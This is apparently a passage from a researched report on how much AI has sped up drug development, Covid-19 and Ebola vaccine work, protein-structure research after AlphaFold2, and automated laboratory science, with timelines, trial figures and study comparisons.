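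The AI-enabled drugs did not do worse in Phase II, which is encouraging because a method that just pushed weak candidates through Phase I would produce more failures in Phase II. However, most of these companies used AI to design molecules for known targets, and such drugs may be more likely to pass Phase I even when designed without AI. The results fit the idea that AI makes better molecules but doesn't yet choose better targets.

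Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the closest to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with software from Schrödinger that combines physics simulations with machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends partly on the definition. Takeda bought it for $4 billion upfront. The drug blocks TYK2, a protein that Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu already targeted. Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that zasocitinib beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison. The FDA is reviewing Phase III results from nearly 3,000 people. Its decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

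Rentosertib is a harder test of AI, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 people, so the result is promising but far from conclusive. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a drug candidate, which it reached in early 2021. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in its Phase III trial more than five years later, in September 2026.

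Other candidates have failed for the usual reasons, either lack of benefit or safety problems. BenevolentAI's eczema drug was safe in a 2023 trial but worked no better than placebo. Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and found a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, but dropped it in 2025 when longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit. Schrödinger stopped a leukaemia trial in August 2025 after the drug contributed to two deaths.

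As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). But AI has helped find a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020 BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for Covid-19, and the FDA approved it for hospitalised patients in 2022. Approval came quickly, just over two years after the proposal, largely because doctors already knew the drug's dose and side effects.

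### What instant discovery would save

For a successful drug, the stages add up to 16 years. If finding and refining the molecule took no time, approval would take 11.5 years, making the process 1.4 times as fast. But most drugs fail, so patients usually have to wait through several attempts before a drug for their disease is approved.

Suppose researchers start work on an untreated disease, and once the first candidate is ready for trials, another follows every year. With a 7.9% chance each, it takes 12.7 candidates on average to get one approval, so the successful one enters trials 11.7 years after the first. Adding the 16 years gives 27.7. Each row below keeps the improvements from the rows above it:

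| Improvement | Chance of approval per candidate | Average years to first approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 27.7 |
| Finding and refining a molecule takes no time | 7.9% | 23.2 |
| Phase I success rises from 52% to 75% | 11.4% | 19.3 |
| Phase II success rises from 29% to 45% | 17.7% | 16.2 |

Instant discovery brings the first approval forward by 4.5 years, and the higher success rates bring it forward by another 7. Instant discovery moves every approval forward once but leaves the interval between new drugs for the disease at 12.7 years. The higher success rates shorten that interval to 5.7 years.

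Cheap discovery could also let companies start two candidates a year instead of one. With instant discovery and no change in success rates, the first approval would come after 17.4 years, but companies would have to pay for twice as many trials and find patients for them. The example also assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently, but if they all act on the same wrong target, they will all fail, however many there are.

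*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender with Scannell and Shaywitz among its authors, reaches a similar conclusion. When the authors modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage, higher success around Phase II helped most. Much AI work still focuses on finding molecules that bind to a target, because good data are plentiful there.

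### Speeding up the trials

Companies could save the most time in a trial by finding enough patients faster, according to the IQVIA Institute. AI can help by searching medical records for people who qualify and by predicting which hospitals will recruit quickly. Companies can also plan Phase II and Phase III as one continuous trial, which removes the gap between them. Covid-19 vaccine makers saved much of their time by overlapping stages. Faster review would help less, since review takes only 1.3 of the 16 years.

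Simpler trials can be fast when the outcome comes quickly. The British RECOVERY trial tested several Covid-19 treatments at once in ordinary hospitals and collected little data beyond what it needed. Within about 100 days of starting in March 2020, it showed that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. This speed was possible because the trial only had to follow patients for 28 days. A drug meant to slow Alzheimer's may need years to show a benefit because the disease progresses slowly, however much computing power researchers have.

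Trials for slow diseases would save the most time by measuring something that changes earlier, such as tumour size or the level of a protein in the blood. This worked for HIV, where the amount of virus in the blood predicted who would fall ill. The same approach failed badly with heart drugs in the 1980s. Doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted death, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a later trial that compared deaths, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

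The FDA already approves some drugs based on early measures and asks for confirmation later. In 2024, Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 such cancer drug approvals that were more than five years old. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 43% of them. Some patients may have lived years longer because they got a good drug early, but others took a toxic, expensive drug that didn't help them.

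Some delays within a trial also protect the volunteers. In London in 2006, doctors gave six healthy men the antibody TGN1412 a few minutes apart, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals. All six had multiple organ failure within a day, though they survived. If the doctors had waited a day after the first man, the other five would have been spared. Regulators now expect such a wait in risky first trials, and it adds very little to ten years of development.

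AI might find better early measures by combining scans, blood tests and genetic data. Shaywitz, who worked on such measures at the drug company Merck, warns that proving that a measure works is slow, because researchers have to follow patients until they know both the early signal and the final outcome. The first drugs for a disease may therefore still need long trials, even if their results make later trials shorter.

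## Covid-19 vaccines: a design in days, then trials, factories and uptake

Scientists at NIH and the US company Moderna designed a Covid-19 vaccine within three days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it 340 days later, after a trial in about 30,000 people. Governments and companies shortened most of the stages in between by overlapping trials and building factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked. They could not speed up infections or immune responses. The supply of doses limited vaccination at first, but in rich countries people's willingness to be vaccinated soon became the limit.

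### From sequence to vaccination

Moderna's vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. A vaccinated person's cells use these instructions to make the spike, a protein on the coronavirus's surface, and the immune system learns to attack that protein. Most of the dates below come from *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the vaccine's designers, and *Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge* (2021), which Moderna's president gave to Congress.

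| Date | Event | Days since the sequence appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | NIH and Moderna settle the design | 3 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for human use | 28 |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch after testing it | 45 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose (Phase I) | 66 |
| 29 May | Phase II starts | 140 |
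| 27 July | Phase III starts | 199 |
| 21 November | Cut-off for the final efficacy results | 316 |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for emergency authorisation | 325 |
| 18 December | FDA authorises the vaccine | 343 |
| 19 April 2021 | All US adults are eligible for a vaccine | 465 |

If the design had taken no time, the FDA might have authorised the vaccine on 15 December instead of 18 December, a speed-up of less than 1%. Testing the first batch alone took 17 days.

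### The earlier work on mRNA and the spike

The design took three days because researchers had done most of the intellectual work before 2020. Biologists discovered mRNA in 1961, but cells break it down quickly and often react to it as they would to an infection. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found that changing one of its chemical building blocks prevents much of this reaction. Other researchers developed tiny particles of fat that protect mRNA and carry it into cells. According to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*, the first human trials of a flu vaccine made this way began in 2015.

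The spike was a separate problem because it changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and the best antibodies recognise its earlier shape. In 2017, researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, found that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with a stiffer one kept it in that shape. In January 2020, NIH scientists made the same changes at the matching positions in the new virus's spike. Moderna started production within five days, before the animal tests. Corbett and colleagues note that a protein vaccine typically takes more than a year to reach this point, so the earlier work also removed a long manufacturing delay.

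The German company CureVac used the same two changes to the spike but left the mRNA's chemical letters unmodified. Its vaccine was only 48% effective in 2021. A lower dose and newer variants may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests the right spike design was not enough.

Hussain Lalani and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the US government had spent $337 million on this key earlier research before the pandemic and $31.6 billion once it began, mostly to buy doses. Private money also paid for much of the work. Moderna alone raised over $5 billion from investors and partner companies in the ten years to February 2021, though part of that came during the pandemic. Cheap cognitive labour could therefore have helped most in the decades before the pandemic, but researchers would still have had to map proteins, vaccinate mice and learn to manufacture mRNA. Moderna had made more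 than 100 batches for human trials in the two years before Covid-19 appeared.

### Overlapping the trials

A company normally waits for the results of one trial phase before it pays for the next. Moderna announced its first Phase I results, which included antibody measurements from just eight volunteers, and 11 days later it started Phase II. It started Phase III 19 days after enrolling the last of 600 people in Phase II, when some of them had not yet had their second dose. Moderna had its final efficacy results 250 days after injecting its first volunteer, whereas the three phases take about nine years for a typical drug.

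Other companies did the same, and some overlapped human trials with animal studies, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office. Overlapping saves time but puts more money at risk, since a company may pay for a large trial of a vaccine that an earlier phase would have ruled out. The US government took on much of that risk, mainly through Operation Warp Speed, launched in May 2020. It committed up to $955 million to Moderna's trials and manufacturing, then ordered 100 million doses for up to $1.5 billion. Warp Speed also backed vaccines based on several technologies, in case one failed.

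It is unclear how much of the speed came from development funding. Pfizer took none from the US government and got its authorisation a week before Moderna. But it had a US order for 100 million doses, worth $1.95 billion, and its partner BioNTech had support from the German government.

The FDA reviewed Moderna's application in 18 days, compared with more than a year for a typical drug. It had published its requirements in advance and reviewed data as they arrived. A week after applying, Moderna submitted longer-term safety data and its final efficacy results. The FDA (2020) considered these, although it had not verified them as thoroughly as the earlier data. Emergency authorisation also requires less evidence than full approval, which Moderna received in January 2022.

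### Waiting for immunity and infections

Volunteers in Moderna's Phase III trial had their second dose about 28 days after the first. Moderna counted Covid-19 cases only from 14 days after the second dose, to give immunity time to develop. The FDA also required a median of two months' safety follow-up after that dose (Healio, 2020). For any one volunteer, the gap between doses and the two-month follow-up add up to about 88 days. The trial met the follow-up requirement after 117 days, so enrolling everyone on the first day would have saved about a month.

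The trial also needed enough people to catch the disease. It had recorded 95 cases by 7 November, after 103 days. Two weeks later it had 196, because more volunteers had passed the 14-day mark and infections were surging across the United States. Of these, 185 were in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine was 94% effective.

People in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 5.7% a year. With 15,000 people in that group, that is roughly 70 cases a month, so the trial would take about two months to reach Moderna's planned 151 cases. At a tenth of the infection rate, it would take almost two years unless Moderna recruited 300,000 volunteers instead of 30,000. Fast recruitment can partly make up for a low infection rate, but only at great expense.

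### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In March 2020, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed avoiding this wait with human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus. Such a trial needs perhaps 100 people and can give a result within weeks. Supporters argued that young, healthy adults faced a low risk of death and could consent to it, as kidney donors do.

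Critics pointed out that doctors had no reliable treatment for Covid-19 in early 2020 and knew nothing about its long-term effects. A trial in young adults also might not show how well a vaccine would protect the elderly, who needed it most, and 100 people are too few to detect uncommon side effects. Supporters replied that a large safety study could run at the same time. Researchers would also have needed months to grow the virus to medical standards and find a suitable dose.

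British researchers carried out the first Covid-19 challenge study in March 2021, after vaccination had begun. They gave the virus to 36 unvaccinated young adults to find the right dose. Eighteen became infected and none became seriously ill, though some lost their sense of smell. This supports the claim that the risk was low, but 18 infections are too few to rule out rare harm.

A challenge trial might have shown in the late summer of 2020 that a Covid-19 vaccine worked. Regulators would still have wanted the safety follow-up, and there were few doses to give out, so it would probably have saved a couple of months at most. Challenge trials could save much more time with a disease that infects few people in any one place.

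### Paying for factories before the results

Companies usually build large vaccine factories only after the trials succeed. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues estimate in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021) that the resulting delay is six months or more. Moderna signed up manufacturing partners in May and June 2020, before Phase III began, and had delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of the year. If it had waited for authorisation, large deliveries might not have started until about June 2021.

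Suppose a government pays $1 billion each for factories for five vaccines, and only one works. It loses $4 billion and gains six months. Castillo and colleagues estimate that the pandemic was costing the world about $1 trillion a month, counting lost education and health as well as output. They also modelled the value of different levels of factory capacity in 2021, where a course is all the doses one person needs:

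| Courses per year | Benefit over two years | Months to vaccinate 70% of people in high-income countries | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | 31.5 | 66 |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | 16.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | 11.5 | 23 |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | 9 | 17.6 |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Adding capacity for another billion vaccine courses a year to an existing 3 billion was worth $989 billion if it was ready in April 2021, but only $576 billion if it was ready in July.

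That is $576 to $989 per course, while manufacturers were getting $6 to $40, so they had little reason to build as much capacity as the world needed. A company paid by the dose also earns the same whether it delivers in one year or three, so it can save money by building a smaller factory. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, recommend that buyers fund factories directly and bear most of the risk of failure.

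Many of these economists had advised governments to do that. One of them, in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), valued the advance commitments at $2.4 trillion if they had raised capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses. Nobody knows how much capacity companies would have built without the commitments. But governments had spent only about $20 billion on vaccines, so the commitments would have been worthwhile even if they had added far less capacity.

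### From too few doses to too few takers

More factories meant more competition for supplies. One vaccine plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week, according to GAO findings reported by FDAnews. By February 2021, Moderna was short of capacity to fill vials. It proposed putting up to 15 doses in each vial instead of 10 to get more vaccine out of the same number of vials, and the FDA agreed in April.

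Vaccination was also slow at first. About 2.8 million Americans had received a first dose by 30 December 2020, short of the government's target of 20 million by the end of the year.

High-income countries had ordered most of the early supply. By February 2021, Israel had given more than 78 doses per 100 people, while Pakistan, Bolivia and several other countries had given fewer than 0.1, according to *How Did We Get Here*. Covax, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India largely stopped exporting doses that spring to deal with its own wave of infections. The table gives approximate coverage:

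| Date | Doses given worldwide | At least one dose, United States | At least one dose, world | At least one dose, low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2021 | 3 billion | 54% | 24% | 1% |
| End of 2021 | 9 billion | 73% | 58% | 9% |
| End of 2022 | 13 billion | 81% | 69% | 25% |

In the United States, supply was the main limit on vaccination for only about four months. Vaccinations peaked at around 3.4 million doses a day in mid-April 2021 and fell to about half a million by early July, even though pharmacies had plenty of doses. The health research group KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented 234,000 American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. The vaccine was already available and free to these people, so faster research or more factories would not have saved them.

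Worldwide, production also stopped being the only constraint. The 9 billion doses given by the end of 2021 equal about 4.5 billion two-dose courses. In the model used by Castillo and colleagues, that capacity is enough to vaccinate 70% of the world by about the middle of 2022. By the end of 2022, only 69% of people had received at least one dose. The model assumes that every dose goes to someone who still needs it, but rich countries gave many people boosters, some people refused vaccination, and poor countries often lacked the staff and refrigeration to use deliveries that arrived late and close to expiry.

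Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year. If every low-income country had reached Covax's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021, vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in those countries.

### Harder targets and the Ebola outbreak of 2026

Covid-19 was an unusually favourable case. Governments spent sums they rarely spend on other diseases, and infections were common enough for a quick trial. Most people also recovered on their own, which suggested that a vaccine could teach the immune system to beat the virus. The immune system hardly ever clears HIV, and after four decades of research there is still no HIV vaccine. Moderna also used mRNA for a vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm babies before birth, but the vaccine failed in 2025 after a four-year Phase III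 trial.

Since 2020, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which paid for Moderna's first batch, has promoted a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak caused by the Bundibugyo virus. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains that scientists had known about this virus since 2007, but it was rare, and they had concentrated on the species behind most earlier outbreaks.

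In the Bundibugyo emergency, CEPI awarded its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, and the Serum Institute made enough material for the first trials in 14 days. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the first volunteers received doses 80 days after the first reported case. Reaching that point took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic of 2014–2016. The 80 days are no faster than Moderna's 66 days in 2020, although the comparison is rough because Moderna's count starts at the publication of the sequence.

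The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus entered an efficacy trial in the DRC on 30 November, 199 days after the outbreak was declared, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine also took 199 days to go from sequence to Phase III. The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses of the Bundibugyo vaccine when the trial began. By then the DRC had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

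The trial offers vaccines to people who have been in contact with a confirmed patient. It needs fewer volunteers because their risk of infection is high, but health workers have to find these contacts first. Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, warned in August that contact tracing was too weak to support a vaccine rollout. They also said the late-stage trials would be delayed unless CEPI raised another $128 million.

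## Protein structures and laboratory science since 2021: more predictions than experiments can test

In July 2021 the AI company Google DeepMind released predicted shapes for about 365,000 proteins, including almost every human one. Biologists had needed half a century to work out the shapes of about 130,000 in the laboratory. They have since used the predictions to solve harder structures and study neglected proteins. But they solve new structures at about the same rate as before, and published early drug research has not shifted in the same way. Newer AI systems also propose hypotheses and experiments, and many scientists say they now have more ideas than they can test.

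### What AlphaFold2 predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically several hundred, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. This shape, or structure, largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists have used cheap DNA sequencing to learn the order of amino acids in hundreds of millions of proteins. Finding a structure by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more, so it has been done for fewer than 0.1% of known proteins.

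DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from many species to find patterns that suggest which amino acids lie close together in the folded protein. It also gives a confidence score for each amino acid's position.

Every two years, researchers hold a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place, and the organisers regard a prediction that scores 90 as being as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged almost 90 in 2020. More than 240 million proteins now have a predicted structure, according to Fortune (2025).

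The predictions can't replace every experiment. In 2024 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 of them with experimental structures and estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 had placed with very high confidence were significantly out of position. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while drug designers often need its shape with a particular molecule attached.

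### A natural experiment in biology

AlphaFold2's success surprised most biologists, and its predictions became available very quickly. They added little to what biologists knew about proteins that already had an experimental structure, but much more to what they knew about the rest. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, therefore treat the release as a natural experiment. This is an event that happens to affect one group much more than another, as if a researcher had arranged it.

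They first looked at the laboratories that solve structures, using 61,638 deposits made to the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits hardly changed after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021. By the end of the period, more than 60% of deposits used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Nor did they switch to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. Some biologists may have kept solving structures because it is the work they trained for. But *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* continued to publish these structures at a similar rate, which suggests that other scientists still wanted them.

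Laboratories did change how they solved difficult structures. Most use X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. The pattern lacks some of the information they need, so they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, ideally one that shares at least 30% of the sequence. Before AlphaFold2, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without such a relative than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. When researchers used the shortcut for proteins without such a relative, they started from an AlphaFold2 prediction more than half the time.

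Most attempts fail at an earlier step, which is probably why this didn't produce more structures. A laboratory must first make the protein, purify it and get it to crystallise. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, give figures for a large US programme that ran from 2000 to 2017. Fewer than 3% of the proteins it chose ended up as structures in the archive, at a cost of roughly $66,000 to $138,000 per structure.

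Hill and Stein then looked at other research, such as papers on what a protein does or how it affects disease. They followed 546,646 proteins, of which about 8% had an experimental structure before the release. Until 2020, research on proteins with and without an experimental structure grew at similar rates. Afterwards, research on proteins without one rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on the others, and the difference reached 35 to 40% by 2024. Papers about proteins without one were also more likely to cite AlphaFold2, which suggests that the predictions caused the shift.

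Because the increase is relative, it doesn't show that biologists did more research in total. If papers on proteins with a structure fell from 100 to 90 a year and papers on proteins without one rose from 50 to 55, the relative increase would be 22%, even though the total fell from 150 to 145. The increase also started from a low level, since before the release the average protein with a structure had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average protein without one.

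The biochemist Andrea Pauli's team knew that a protein on the surface of the zebrafish egg was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of another protein, which had no known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that this second protein joins two others on the sperm to recognise the egg. They still had to do the experiments that confirmed it.

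Hill and Stein found no clear evidence of a similar shift in early drug research towards proteins that had lacked a structure. They used ChEMBL, a public database of tests of whether candidate molecules bind to a protein. Their estimate is imprecise and companies keep many tests secret, so the study could have missed a modest change.

Biologists had probably not already solved the structure of every protein worth targeting. By one estimate, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of those. Hill and Stein think companies are more likely to be waiting for evidence of what a protein does in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking the newly predicted proteins to disease have increased, so drug tests may follow. But Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026)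 that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully speed up drug discovery.

### More structures per user, but not in total

Other studies seem to contradict the flat total. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, studied researchers who used AlphaFold2. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins whose structures it predicts well with those it predicts badly. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked how often the field worked on new kinds of protein.

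| Study | Comparison | Structures deposited | Work on new proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Whole field, before and after the release | About the same rate | Not measured for structures |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who built on AlphaFold2 and other structural biologists | 45–49% higher rate | More unusual structures |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with full confident predictions and proteins with none | 41% more | No rise in first structures |
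| Sun and colleagues | Whole field and its earlier trend | Not measured | 4.4 percentage points above trend by late 2024 |

Researchers who use AlphaFold2 can deposit more protein structures without raising the total number deposited. Those who adopt a new tool early may already have been planning to expand their work. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar earlier careers, but this matching cannot fully account for differences in their plans. Laboratories also compete for money and equipment, so some of the users' gains may have been offset by losses at other laboratories.

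Laboratories can likewise shift their work from one kind of protein to another. Suppose they used to deposit 100 structures a year of well-predicted proteins and 100 of badly predicted ones, and now deposit 117 and 83. They now deposit 41% more structures of well-predicted proteins than of badly predicted ones, but the total is still 200.

Researchers who built on AlphaFold2 published only about 2.5% more papers, according to a study published by the Innovation Growth Lab. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers' work as a whole saw no such increase. The lab had support from Google DeepMind, and describes the analysis as independent and the findings as not conclusive.

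The disagreement about new proteins is harder to resolve. Sun and colleagues sorted proteins into families with similar sequences and counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same family more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and it stopped falling after AlphaFold2. The 4.4-point gain therefore assumes that the decline would otherwise have continued at the same rate. But papers that cited AlphaFold2 studied 38% more novel sequences than other papers from the same period, which is some evidence of a real effect.

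Mohnen and Gans found that most of the additional work was on proteins that already had a structure, where deposits rose by 64%. Laboratories were finding new shapes of these proteins, or their shapes with other molecules attached. First structures did not increase, and they were more often of proteins similar to ones that biologists had already solved. This lack of increase is compatible with the halted decline that Sun and colleagues report, but they see the change mainly among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently, where Mohnen and Gans find no increase in first structures. Until someone reconciles the two datasets, it is safer to say that AlphaFold2 changed how laboratories used their capacity than that it led them to study less familiar proteins.

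Mohnen and Gans also point out that developers train protein-prediction systems on experimental structures, so if laboratories solve fewer unusual proteins, developers will have less data to train future systems.

### Hypotheses in two days

Co-Scientist, another Google DeepMind system, proposes hypotheses. It uses many AI agents built on a language model to generate, criticise and rank ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes two tests of it.

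José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues spent most of a decade working out how a type of antibiotic resistance spreads between species of bacteria. They found that pieces of bacterial DNA acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new hosts. In 2024, before the team had published the finding, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations and ranked the team's own first.

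Having that idea at the start could have saved the team years. But Penadés knew it was right only because the team had already done the experiments. If they had started from the list of five, they would still have had to find out which was true. The problem was also easier than it sounds. Penadés told New Scientist in 2025 that the pieces of the answer were already in published papers and that Co-Scientist had put them together.

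Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or liver scarring. He chose two candidates after reading the literature, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and helped liver cells regenerate, while neither of Peltz's drugs helped.

Five drugs are too few to show whether Co-Scientist is better at selecting them. If two of the five work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at a biotechnology company, told New Scientist that drugs of this kind were already known to act against fibrosis. A drug that works in liver cells would also need much more testing before it could become a treatment.

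Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed a drug for a common cause of blindness. According to Blekhman, both systems did in hours the reading and analysis that would usually take a team weeks or months. Google DeepMind agrees that testing has become the bottleneck. It has opened a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays outside scientists to test hypotheses that its agents help produce.

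### What scientists say about their own bottlenecks

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). The researchers said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

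Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output. For the 46% who spend more than a quarter, a saving of seven hours shrinks to less than 5.25. Health and life scientists reported spending the largest share, because checking a prediction in their fields can mean running an experiment.

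The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. It also relies on people's impressions, and bottlenecks can move for reasons other than AI, such as cuts in equipment funding. Fifteen of the 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Google sells AI to researchers, which is a reason to be more cautious about the seven hours than about the backlog.

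A growing backlog need not be a bad sign if AI also improves the ideas that labs test first. But Codreanu says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses. About half of the respondents also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the backlog may be plausible but not very important ideas.

Scientists' messages to AI also suggest that it helps mostly with desk work. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

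### How automated laboratories work

One response is to automate the experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the result to choose the next experiment. The software usually keeps a statistical model of how the outcome depends on the ingredients and conditions, and selects combinations that are predicted to work well or where the model's predictions are uncertain.

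Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose making experimental validation cheaper by running fewer rounds and spending less on each measurement. For example, a quick hardness test can often replace a slower test of a metal's strength, but not if hidden pores have weakened the metal. They have not yet reported results. They also cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, who secretly shuffled the experimental results they gave to AI agents. The agents often still chose the same next experiments, so they had not been learning from the results, though newer models may do better.

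Robots are good at handling small amounts of liquid. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani and colleagues at North Carolina State University built a system in which chemicals flow continuously past a sensor that takes a reading every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data as an earlier method in which each reaction had to settle before it was measured.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's robots over six rounds. The aim was to make a protein cheaply without living cells, and the cost fell from a previous best of $698 per gram to $422. The companies tested only one protein, which is easy to measure because it glows, and people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures.

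Solid materials are harder. At the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. In 2023 its builders reported that it had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. Google DeepMind's program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. At a rate of 41 materials every 17 days, one A-Lab would need more than 400 years to make all 380,000.

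Even the 41 claimed successes are in dispute. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and other chemists went through the X-ray results in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two thirds of the 41 were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The predicted versions had each element in its own position, and the automated analysis had not reliably distinguished them from the known compounds. The robots had made samples faster than the software could reliably identify them. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

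(A widely shared 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed to measure how AI affected materials discovery at a large company. Nobody should cite it as evidence. MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and asked for the paper's withdrawal.)

### Experiments that are hard to automate

James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate little beyond some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The equipment is also expensive. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories, and Britain has an £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. Google DeepMind recommends more public spending of this kind, which would make its own hypothesis-writing systems more useful.

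Other experiments are held up by a shortage of something that robots cannot supply. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give the examples of rare-earth metals, time on giant particle colliders and volunteers for clinical trials. If AI helps doctors tailor treatments to smaller groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

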